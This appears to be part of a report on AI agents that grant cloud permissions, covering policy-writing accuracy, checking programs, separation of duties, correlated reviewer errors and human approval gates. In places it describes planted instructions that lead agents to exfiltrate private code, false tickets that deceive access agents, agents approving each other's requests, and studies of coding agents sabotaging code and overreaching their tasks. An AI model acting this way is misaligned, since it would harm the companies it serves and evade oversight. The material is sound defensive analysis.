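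People working alone set a low standard. Only about half added the new users correctly, even though they only had to choose the right policy and include at least half of the right users. Most participants reported more than three years' experience, but they were freelancers hired for the study and may have taken less care than administrators who have to live with the results.

The trial doesn't show how well the agent would do alone, because Bono and colleagues only compared people who had its suggestions with people who didn't. They also didn't measure how often people accepted a bad suggestion. Even with help, the administrators scored only 0.46 at finding missing policies, so neither group's work would have been safe to apply unchecked.

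### How accurately models write policies

Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025), in *CloudFix*, tested models on the harder job of repairing faulty AWS policies. They collected 282 such policies from posts on a help forum. For each policy, they generated a list of requests that the repaired version had to allow or deny.

The model wrote a repair, and ordinary software checked it against the list. If the policy still got some requests wrong, the model tried again, up to five times. In one version of the test, the model also received a report of which policy statements had caused each error. The table shows the percentage of policies that ended up handling every request correctly.

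| Requests on the list | Without the error report | With the error report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2 | 84.0 |
| 20 | 52.8 | 60.3 |
| 30 | 22.3 | 54.3 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

These results are for CodeLlama, the best of four small open models. With 30 requests and the error report, the other three fully repaired between 6.7% and 13.8% of the policies. All four models were far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to what an access agent could do now.

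Some of the model's repairs were nearly right but left out an explicit denial. Worse repairs dropped a condition, such as a restriction on network addresses, or replaced the intended principal with an invented one. Of the policies in the worst category, 46% showed no improvement because the model kept producing text that wasn't a valid policy.

An invalid policy is the least dangerous of these errors, because AWS will reject it. A policy that is missing a denial or condition is still valid, and may work for the person who asked for it while also letting others in. The company might not notice until somebody misuses the access. Anyone testing an access agent should therefore count errors that widen access separately from errors that block work.

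*Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models wrote valid policies and did well on simple specifications, but needed carefully structured prompts to produce precise ones. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) recommends testing what a generated policy allows instead of judging it by the quality of the model's explanation.

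### Comparing the three

No study has tested a person, a script and an agent on the same permission decisions, so any comparison has to combine different kinds of evidence.

| | Person | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | High on complex policies, and often grants too much | Low when carrying out its rule, but repeats any mistake in the rule | Depends on the model and the task, and can include errors that widen access |
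| Speed | Minutes to days | Almost immediate | Seconds to minutes, at any hour |
| Exposure to manipulation | Persuasion and fatigue | False input, or changes to its code | Any text it reads |
| Predictability | Moderate | High | Low, because similar requests can get different answers |
| Accountability | A named person | The script's author and owner | Whoever deployed it or approved its decision |

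The agent's main advantage over a script is that it can handle a task nobody anticipated. A script can grant log access whenever a release fails, but it can't read an unusual ticket and work out that the coder needs one particular database table. The agent's main advantage over a person is capacity. A person making 600 decisions a day may stop reading the requests carefully, which removes much of the benefit of having a person decide.

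An agent's mistakes can be more correlated than those of several people. Ten administrators reviewing different requests may each make mistakes, but they are unlikely to all fall for the same misleading sentence. If one access agent handles every request, a sentence that deceives it once may work repeatedly. A script has this weakness too, but an attacker can only make it do what its rule already permits.

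Accountability is harder to compare because an agent can't bear consequences. The company can record the ticket the agent read and the explanation it gave, but the explanation may not show what caused the decision. Someone still has to be responsible for choosing the agent and setting limits on the permissions it can grant.

### The model proposes and a program checks

A company can combine an agent's judgement with a script's predictability. The access agent chooses the grant but has no right to change permissions. It fills in a form with the recipient, the role, the duration and the ticket number. A fixed program then does the following:

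1. It rejects the form if any field is missing or contains a value that the company hasn't listed.
2. It checks that the recipient may have this role and that the duration is within the limit.
3. It looks up the ticket itself, to confirm that the ticket is open and assigned to the recipient.
4. It adds the proposed grant to the graph of the fleet and searches for a path to an administrator.
5. If every check passes, it makes the grant, sets the expiry time and records both the proposal and the result.

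If a proposal fails a check, the program refuses it or holds it for a person. Of the seven administrative rights, the agent now has only the first, to recommend a change, while the program has the fourth, to grant from a fixed list. An attacker who deceives the agent can still get a bad proposal through, but only if it passes every check.

The checking software is much faster than the model. In the test by Hall and colleagues with 30 requests and the error report, the model took an average of about nine minutes per policy, while the software took about one second. The software translates the policy and each request into logical formulas, and a program called a solver determines whether the policy allows the request.

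But a check covers only the requests someone thought to include. If the agent rewrites a policy and leaves out the denial that protects the payment logs, the policy still passes unless the list includes a request to read those logs. Hall and colleagues tested some repaired policies on similar requests that weren't on the list, and the policies handled 84.9% of them correctly. The company should therefore write the list of forbidden requests without relying on the access agent. It could also have the program compare the old and new policies and hold any change that allows something new.

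### Limits on combinations and time

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* extends this idea with a design in which an agent can ask for extra permissions, but a fixed program outside the model issues them for a limited time and counts them against a budget.

The program also tracks dangerous combinations. In the main example, no agent may combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. The program labels an agent for each of these it has had, and the labels stay for the whole session, even after a permission expires, because the agent may remember what it read. If a worker has read customers' tickets and then invoices, the program won't let it publish anything on the website, a restriction that a permissions boundary can't enforce.

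The cost per minute of an agent's extra permissions is

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …), where s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here w is the power of each permission, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing. h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has recently made many requests. φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the agent already has. If the agent has one of the three parts, s is 1.5, and if it has two, s is 3. The program refuses any request that would complete the combination, whatever the budget.

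In a simulated attack, an instruction planted in a public repository tells an agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent asks for permission to read one private repository after another. The first permission uses 3.5 units a minute from a budget of 600, and all eight together use 49.3 units a minute. The budget runs out about 18 minutes after the first request, and the program withdraws all eight permissions. It also refuses both attempts to publish.

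The parameters are illustrative, and nobody has tested the design on a working agent. The budget limits how long an agent can hold private data, but copying the data may take seconds, so the protection against publishing matters more. That protection depends on correct labels and on every route to the data passing through the program. It doesn't track data that one agent sends to an unrelated agent. It also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner makes an exception.

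These rules hold whatever the model does, which is the main reason to put them in a separate program. They can't ensure that the agent chooses well, and a false ticket can still pass every check.

For routine requests, the company may not need the model. If every agent investigating a failed release should get an hour of log access, a script can grant it after checking only the ticket's status. The access agent is useful where the right choice among several permitted roles depends on the details of the task. The company could use Microsoft's report-only approach to find those cases. For a few weeks, the program would record the agent's proposals without applying them, and the company could compare them with the permissions workers used.

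## Which steps of a permission change should be kept in separate hands?

If the access agent can only propose a grant and a fixed program has to check it, neither can widen access alone. Businesses have divided sensitive work this way for centuries, mainly to prevent fraud. It also protects against honest mistakes, which makes it useful for agents.

### Two keys

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists this idea among its design principles as separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys. Once they hold the keys separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose the information (quoted in Shostack, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*); of these, deception is the main worry for agents.

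David Clark and David Wilson adapted the idea to business in *A Comparison of Military and Commercial Data Security Policy* (1987). They argued that military security was mostly about secrecy, whereas companies worry more about false or improper changes to their records. In their model, users can change important data only by running approved programs, and the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. Buying a part might take four steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising payment. If a different person does each, no one acting alone can get the company to pay for a part that never arrived. Researchers held a workshop in response to the paper that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

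Clark and Wilson also required that an administrator who approves a program, or changes the list of who may run it, not be allowed to run it. Under this rule, an access agent that decides who may deploy to production must not be able to deploy. Kubernetes has the opposite rule, that an administrator must hold any permission it grants.

Separation can be static, meaning no principal may ever hold both roles, or dynamic, meaning a principal may hold both but can't use both in the same transaction. Suppose the software company runs two access agents, and each occasionally needs more access itself. A static rule would stop them from ever requesting anything, while a dynamic rule would let each approve the other's requests but not its own.

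Dynamic separation is harder to enforce because the system has to record who did what in each transaction. Nash and Poland described a dynamic rule from commercial practice that companies could implement efficiently, but that the US government's standard security mechanisms of the time couldn't enforce on their own.

Dynamic separation also has a weakness when used for agents, because the two access agents could approve whatever the other asks for without breaking the rule. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an industry analysis that also warns that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. Companies often accept dynamic separation because they have too few staff for static separation. An extra agent costs much less than an extra employee, so companies can usually afford static separation for their agents.

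### Five duties

A permission change involves five duties: requesting it, approving it, applying it, setting the ceiling, and auditing the result. In the log-access example, the coder, the access agent and Google Cloud's service handled the first three, and a person on the security team set the ceiling. Suppose the company adds an auditor, a sixth agent that reads the record of grants every night and reports anything odd to the security team.

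| One principal holds both | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Requesting and approving | The coder approves its own log access, so a planted instruction has to deceive only one agent |
| Requesting and applying | The coder asks for an hour and enters a month |
| Requesting and setting the ceiling | The coder adds production access to the list, then makes a request that looks routine |
| Requesting and auditing | The coder tries twenty requests to find one that gets through, and nobody hears about the other nineteen |
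| Approving and applying | The access agent grants something nobody asked for, or something wider than it approved |
| Approving and setting the ceiling | The access agent raises the limit whenever a request exceeds it |
| Approving and auditing | The access agent reviews its own decision and believes the same false ticket again |
| Applying and setting the ceiling | A fault in the program that makes grants can also remove the limit that would have contained it |
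| Applying and auditing | The program makes a grant and leaves it out of the record |
| Setting the ceiling and auditing | Someone raises the limit for ten minutes, lowers it again and deletes both entries |

Approving a permission change and applying it are the least dangerous steps to combine, provided that someone else controls the limit on what can be granted and the audit record. A bad grant then stays within that limit, and the auditor can find it. Setting the limit and auditing are the most important steps to keep separate from everything else, because they limit and expose mistakes in the other steps.

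Separating approval from application also creates a risk that the change applied will differ from the one approved. Jing built a system with a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor, and testing showed that early versions let an agent change an action after approval or reuse an approval. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the exact content of the action and letting it work only once. An approval for the coder should therefore specify the recipient, role and duration, and the program should refuse to use it a second time.

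Jing's record of events also lost entries when several processes wrote to it at once, about 10% with two processes and 31% with eight. An auditor that reads only the record would miss any grants among the lost entries, even though nobody had hidden them. The auditor should also compare the record with the permissions that agents actually hold.

*L3M* (2026) describes a system that builds in this separation. The system runs agents that extend themselves, and it lets an agent issue grants to its children but never to itself. In one of the paper's examples, the agent that builds a program can't run it, and the agent that runs it can't change it. The software company needs a similar separation for the program that checks grants. If that program's code is in the repository the coder works on, and the deployer releases whatever the coder writes, the coder can rewrite the approval rules without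 holding any administrative right.

### When taking access away does harm

An agent that can only remove access can still cause a security violation. Saltzer and Schroeder counted unauthorised denial of use as one, alongside unauthorised release and modification of information.

The access agent might notice that the auditor hasn't read the payment records for a month and withdraw that permission as unused. This looks like ordinary least privilege, but it leaves nobody checking payments. An attacker trying to hide something could plant a ticket suggesting this change. The access agent could also revoke the deployer's access halfway through a release, leaving half the servers on the old version, or revoke the access of the only engineer who could reverse its mistakes.

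Removals can widen access, for example by deleting an explicit denial or taking an agent out of a group whose policy contains one.

If a static separation-of-duties rule bars auditors from approving grants, removing an agent from the auditor role makes it eligible to become an approver. Removing it and then appointing it as an approver both follow the rules, but the agent can then approve access it was recently supposed to audit.

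Quick revocation is still valuable, since an intruder can gain full control in minutes. The company could let the access agent immediately suspend grants to the four working agents, but not change denials, the auditor's access or any person's access. The program would save the earlier permissions, so whoever reverses a mistaken suspension doesn't have to reconstruct them.

### Do two agents count as two parties?

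Adding a second agent doesn't always mean that both are needed to act. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority replication, where an added agent can do the same thing alone, from authority separation, where both must take part. They listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of credentials, and identified the smallest group that could bring about each one in 13 configurations of three coding agents.

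In two modes of OpenAI's Codex, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes required a second party, which was the user in one mode and a language model in the other. With full access, the agent could achieve all 599 outcomes alone. A mode's name did not reliably indicate what an agent could do. OpenCode's planning mode restricts file editing, but the agent could still make the same changes through the command line, so the mode did not change which outcomes a single agent could achieve. Helper agents started by Codex had as much authority as the original agent.

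If two access agents make independent mistakes, requiring both to approve a request lets through far fewer bad requests than letting either approve alone. Suppose each agent misses 5% of bad requests. An attacker who can try both agents gets 9.75% of bad requests approved when one approval is enough, but only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) when both must approve.

That second figure depends heavily on the two agents making independent errors. If the second agent misses 60% of the bad requests the first missed, 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% get through, and the company would grant 30 out of 1,000 instead of two or three.

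Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the reviewers' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each has a 5% error rate, the probability that both fail is 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, and at ρ = 1 the two always fail together.

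| Correlation | Both reviewers miss | Compared with independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1 times |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 6 times |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | 8 times |
| 0.58 | 3.0% | 12 times |
| 1 | 5.0% | 20 times |

### How often models make the same mistakes

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether 15 open-weight models would accept false claims. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.25, after adjusting for each model's tendency to answer yes. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. The second classifier caught only 39% to 43% of the better one's mistakes, missing about 60%, as in the example. But these classifiers had error rates of around 20%, at which two often fail together by chance. Reviewers with 5% error rates would probably share a smaller fraction of their misses.

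Using models from different families helped little. For one type of classifier, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both readers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, that share rose slightly. Accuracy mattered more, so a company should look for a more accurate second reviewer before it looks for one from a different model family.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found higher correlations, averaging 0.39, among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The nine judges provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to fail together on fewer than one. Human annotators also shared mistakes, but less often, and were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges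 across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. Many of the items were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. That figure measures which wrong answer the models choose once both have failed, so it is different from the 60% in the example. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse has just one way to be wrong. More relevant here, the paper also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

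Majority voting can overrule a model that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. An approval process that lets any reviewer block a grant can act on a lone correct refusal, but it also blocks every good request that any reviewer wrongly refuses.

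Hardware code review is closer to permission review, because the reviewer compares a fixed piece of work with a written specification. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models 114 faulty modules and 114 correct ones, one at a time. Eleven models missed at most 3.5% of the faults. There was only one module that all 12 models got wrong, and the cause was an error in the benchmark's own material. These results are much more encouraging than those on language questions.

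The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. If two reviewers each wrongly refuse 10% of good requests, and their errors are independent, requiring both to approve blocks 19% of good requests. Mahmud asked the same model five times and got five identical verdicts on 93% to 94% of items, so a second copy of the access agent would add almost nothing as a reviewer. Models missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 artificial ones in the same designs, so a company that tests its reviewers on invented bad grants may overestimate how well they catch real ones.

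### How far this carries over to permissions

None of these studies measured shared errors in permission reviews. Checking whether a grant matches a clear rule resembles Mahmud's task, and two good models might do it well. Judging whether the reason on a ticket is honest and sufficient is more like the language tasks, where models often failed together.

Some evidence suggests that models make characteristic mistakes about access. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a model that turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. Of the policies it wrote to deny access, 62.5% contained faulty denials. A reviewer prone to similar mistakes might accept such a policy, though the study tested only how models write policies.

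Attackers make the problem worse. The correlations were measured on ordinary questions, but an attacker can try false tickets on several public models and send one that they all accept. For such a ticket, the correlation could be close to 1 even if the company chose two models that rarely fail together on ordinary requests.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) is more optimistic about agents as reviewers. It argues that several agents, perhaps built on different models, should have to agree before a change goes ahead. It accepts that models from one family may miss the same flaws when reviewing code as when writing it, and recommends specialised models for security reviews. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a review needs a fixed, mechanical standard to be reliable. For permissions, the company can keep its checking program and add a second model to judge the reason for the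 request. The program is the more independent of the two because persuasive text doesn't affect it.

### Other things two agents can share

Two agents with different models can still fail together for other reasons:

- They may read the same text. If both rely on the coder's explanation, one planted sentence can mislead both. The second reviewer should start from the engineer's original request and shouldn't see the first reviewer's verdict.
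- Their credentials may come from the same source, as with agents made from one Microsoft blueprint. A thief could then request access as one agent and approve it as the other.
- The same operator may control both. An administrator who can edit both agents' instructions can undo the separation, and so can an attacker with that administrator's account.
- They may use the same model provider, so that one update changes how both behave or one outage stops both.
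- They may cooperate, as copies of one model did across AISI's test runs, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Agents that request and approve access should have no way to exchange messages except through the request form.

### When everyone leaves safety to someone else

Dividing work can also make each agent less careful. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

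One study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the results show which one the agents gave up.

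Programs built by teams caught far fewer cases with three of the models. The drop was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview dropped least, by three points, and the others dropped by between 12 and 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the same model behaves alone.

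The teams tested the finished sepsis program less often, discovered harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Agents kept to their own part of the work, and some explained the harm away or left it to others. Differences in testing, discovery and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but only 16% in the recommender task. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the 84% figure doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

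They also tried several remedies. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, with a single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

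The safety lead was one of the eight coders, with responsibility for the whole system and authority to change any file. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety.

In the software company, the deployer might notice that it can attach an administrator role and say nothing, because permissions are the access agent's job. The access agent might judge each request separately and never check what all the grants allow together. Someone other than the access agent has to be responsible for checking the combined access. A safety lead with the powers Srinivasan and colleagues gave theirs could approve, apply and audit its own changes.

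The auditor is a better choice. After each grant, it could search the graph of the fleet for new escalation paths, and it could be allowed to stop further grants but not to make any. It needs some power to block, since the checking agent in MasDrift had none and made little difference. Srinivasan and colleagues tested a similarly independent role, an ethics lead outside the usual chain of command, in teams that wrote consulting proposals. With Opus 4.1, the team with this lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent. But the lead had authority over the team, and nobody has tested one that can only stop work. If the auditor stops grants by mistake, agents keep the access they have until it expires, which is much less disruptive than revoking it in the middle of a release.

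## When does human approval stop a bad grant?

A person can be the second party to a permission change, which avoids some of the mistakes that two models would share. The change then waits until the person approves it. This stops a bad grant only if the person can tell what the grant would do and is still reading requests carefully.

### One change through the gate

Suppose the software company wants a new nightly backup. To set it up, the deployer needs permission to attach the backup role to a server, and María has to approve this. A sound gate would work as follows:

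1. The request names one exact change, its reason and its expiry. The deployer may attach the backup role, for ticket 4417, until 18:00.
2. A fixed program works out what the deployer could reach after the change and adds this to the request. No agent can edit this part.
3. María opens the request on a separate site, where she signs in with a credential that no agent can issue or reset.
4. If she approves, the program ties her approval to the exact content of the request. The approval covers nothing else and works once.
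5. If she hasn't answered by the deadline, the program refuses the request.
6. Just before making the change, the program repeats step 2. If another grant has altered the result in the meantime, it asks her again.

| What María sees | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy change | Adds permission to attach one role |
| In practice | The deployer can choose the code that runs with the backup role |
| Newly reachable | All stored files, including archived invoices |
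| Ends | 18:00 |
| What remains afterwards | Any server already running with the role |

If María saw only the policy text, she would see only the first row, which looks harmless. Approval prompts for coding agents have the same problem. In 31 of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a command to run a setup script can look routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

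María also needs to be able to say whether she is refusing the expiry time or refusing to let the deployer use the backup role at all. If the form doesn't distinguish these, the deployer might respond to her refusal by asking for the same access another way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend separating the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. They also warn that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired of being asked, not because they have a stable preference, so ten approvals from María shouldn't become a standing rule.

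### Temporary elevation and multi-party approval

Temporary elevation gives a principal extra permissions for a limited time, as with the coder's hour of log access. In AWS's temporary delegation for vendors, the vendor's request supplies the values for a policy template that AWS has already reviewed. According to AWS, those values stay fixed for the session.

A temporary administrative right needs nearly as much scrutiny as a permanent one. If the deployer's right to issue keys lasts only an hour, the keys it issues in that hour can still work the next day.

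AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes a team of people, a set number of whom must approve each request. If a team of five needs three approvals, the third triggers the operation automatically. A request lasts 24 hours, and AWS counts a missing answer as a rejection. Once the team is active, its administrator needs the team's approval to change its members or the number of approvals required. An access agent acting as administrator therefore couldn't appoint more lenient approvers on its own.

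According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, the service checks the requester's permissions before it sends the request to the approval team and again before it carries out the operation, which runs with those permissions. The requester must therefore already have the dangerous right, unlike an access agent that only submits proposed changes to a separate program.

Whoever controls the approvers' logins might also be able to vote in their place. Administrators of the sign-in system could once reset an approver's credentials and impersonate that person. AWS closed this route in February by requiring approvers to also enter a six-digit code sent to their registered email address (AWS, 2026). An access agent with rights over sign-ins is in the same position as those administrators, so the company has to keep it out of the approvers' accounts and email.

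However, María can't use this service for the deployer's request. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists only certain operations on backup vaults and payment keys, none of which changes a role or a permissions boundary. The details it lists for approvers include the requester, the operation and the requester's comments, but not what the operation would make reachable. For permission changes, the company would have to build most of the gate itself. Other providers cover different operations. Snowflake, a data platform, released its own multi-party approval in August 2026, and Kawabata (2026) used it to require a second approver for a network policy change.

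### How closely people look

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, also described there, researchers replaced the text of one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

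An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so adding their judgement to the classifier's would have made little difference.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, so an administrator protecting her own company's systems might refuse more often. Even so, the results give little reason to expect a person to catch a bad grant at the end of a long queue.

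People also miss harm that an agent has hidden. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, over 100 developers each worked with a coding agent for about five hours, and 94% failed to detect its sabotage. When a safety monitor warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time.

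Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules settled few decisions in advance. They later approved 67% of the overreaching actions that triggered a prompt. This rate isn't strictly comparable with the other group's, because participants who chose "never" for a category got no prompts for it. If María never wants an agent to edit a ceiling, she should write a denial instead of a rule that requires her approval each time.

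Awareness of the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. Among careful code reviewers it was 61%, hardly better than among others.

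Showing people the concrete change may help. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve privileged commands or changes to production settings without close review. These are self-reports, and careful people may be more likely to inspect diffs. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This suggests that people look harder at larger and rarer decisions, though some users may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

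Many organisations are removing approvals. The security company Illumio, whose products limit what systems can reach, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in October 2026. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and that only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that 26% were comfortable with AI granting or revoking access permissions unsupervised.

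Other surveys suggest more caution. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. In a poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 36% said people approve most AI actions beforehand, and 20% didn't know how their organisation oversees AI decisions. These results don't necessarily conflict with Illumio's, because a company may let agents decide some things and hesitate over others.

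### Two thousand requests a day

Suppose the software company has 200 agents and each makes ten requests a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing all 2,000 takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. Two full-time reviewers could just about manage it, but each would pass the fiftieth request within half an hour. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had seen that many prompts refused only about one dangerous command in twenty.

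Now suppose that 2% of requests alter administrative rights, and only these 40 go to María. If she spends five minutes on each, ten times as long as before, the reviews take 3 hours and 20 minutes in total, a fifth of the original time. But the saving depends on how many requests alter administrative rights. If 10% did, five-minute reviews would again take 16 hours and 40 minutes.

This is a reason to decide which changes need human approval based on their consequences. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows that when reviewers tire, sending them more requests can make a system less safe, so safety is highest when only some actions go to a person. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends specifying the oversight for each kind of sensitive action, including payments, deletions and permission changes, and allowing lighter checks for low-risk steps. In the software company, a program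 could grant an hour of log access from a fixed list, while María would decide on new rights to attach roles, issue credentials or change what a role permits.

Fewer requests don't guarantee careful review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who rarely need to intervene lose the ability to do so effectively. The company should therefore measure how carefully María reviews proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long approvers take and how often they refuse or edit a proposal. It also describes habituation tests, in which reviewers receive proposals containing a serious mistake, which the system blocks from taking effect even if they are approved. One such proposal a day would add five minutes to María's work and give her some practice at refusing.

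AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes trial requests that confirm whether approvers are active and reachable. A team that approves everything could pass this test, because it doesn't check whether approvers would reject a bad grant.

### When a sensitive request skips review

Requiring approval based on a request's consequences depends on sorting requests correctly, and a sensitive one could be classified as routine. Yan measured this risk for a language model that sorted tools by reading their names, descriptions and input formats. With a rule meant to block one kind of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

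If a model sorted the company's requests with the same error rates, María's day would look like this:

| How requests reach María | Requests a day | Review time | Sensitive requests that skip review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, 30 seconds each | 2,000 | 16 h 40 min | 0 |
| Perfect sorting, five minutes each | 40 | 3 h 20 min | 0 |
| Model sorts | about 113 | about 9½ hours | 5 or 6 |
| Model sorts, uncertain cases go to María | about 173 | about 14½ hours | 4 or 5 |

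False alarms cause most of the extra work because routine requests are much more common than sensitive ones. María could probably dismiss many false alarms in less than five minutes. Yan's test also deliberately included ambiguous tools, so a model sorting familiar requests might do better. But Yan didn't test misleading descriptions, which an attacker would use.

The company can avoid much of this problem by sorting requests by operation instead of description. Each request has to specify an operation, such as assigning the log-reader role to the coder for an hour. A fixed program can compare that operation with a short list of routine ones and send everything else to María, including operations that the cloud provider adds later. An agent then can't avoid her review by describing its request as routine.

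Whoever writes the list could still mistake the right to attach a role for a routine permission. The program should therefore check what the recipient could reach by combining each routine grant with the access it already has, because an attacker could split one large request into several small ones. This check still misses escalation paths that the company hasn't mapped.

For these reasons, a person should also check a sample of the routine grants afterwards. If María checks 5% of them, she reads about 98 a day, which takes 49 minutes at 30 seconds each. If five sensitive requests a day were skipping review, one would appear in her sample about every four days. She might still miss it, but the grant would be temporary and below the ceiling.

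### Emergencies

Some decisions can't wait for María to approve them. An intruder can gain administrator rights within minutes, but 600 security chiefs surveyed by the security company Trellix reported that detection and response took an average of 15 hours (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). AWS also warns that multi-party approval may not suit operations that must run immediately.

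The access agent should therefore be able to suspend a working agent's grants without prior approval. A mistaken suspension may delay a release, but the company could lose control of its account while a necessary suspension waits for approval. This applies only to changes that a person can quickly reverse, such as switching off the coder's access to the logs, and not to deleting the coder's identity or files.

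Restoring access should need approval, because an attacker who controls the coder will ask for its access back and can have the model write a convincing explanation. For the same reason, a suspension should stay in force until someone approves lifting it. A request for more access should fail if nobody answers. A company that can't leave an agent suspended overnight needs someone on call.

An attacker could also trigger false alarms to halt the fleet or to wear down the person restoring access. After twenty false alarms in one night, Ingrid might approve the twenty-first restoration without reading it. The company should alert someone at the first suspension and limit how many agents the access agent can suspend before a person has to step in.

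Urgency is a poor reason to widen access without approval. If the deployer asks for administrator rights to stop an outage, the request may come from the attacker who caused the outage. The company can prepare a narrow set of emergency permissions in advance, so that Ingrid can approve them quickly.

Human approval can also stop working altogether. Approvers who can't sign in can't vote, and AWS counts their silence as rejection. In a team of five that needs three approvals, someone who disables three logins can block every request, including one to undo the damage. An access agent that manages employees' accounts could do this by accident.

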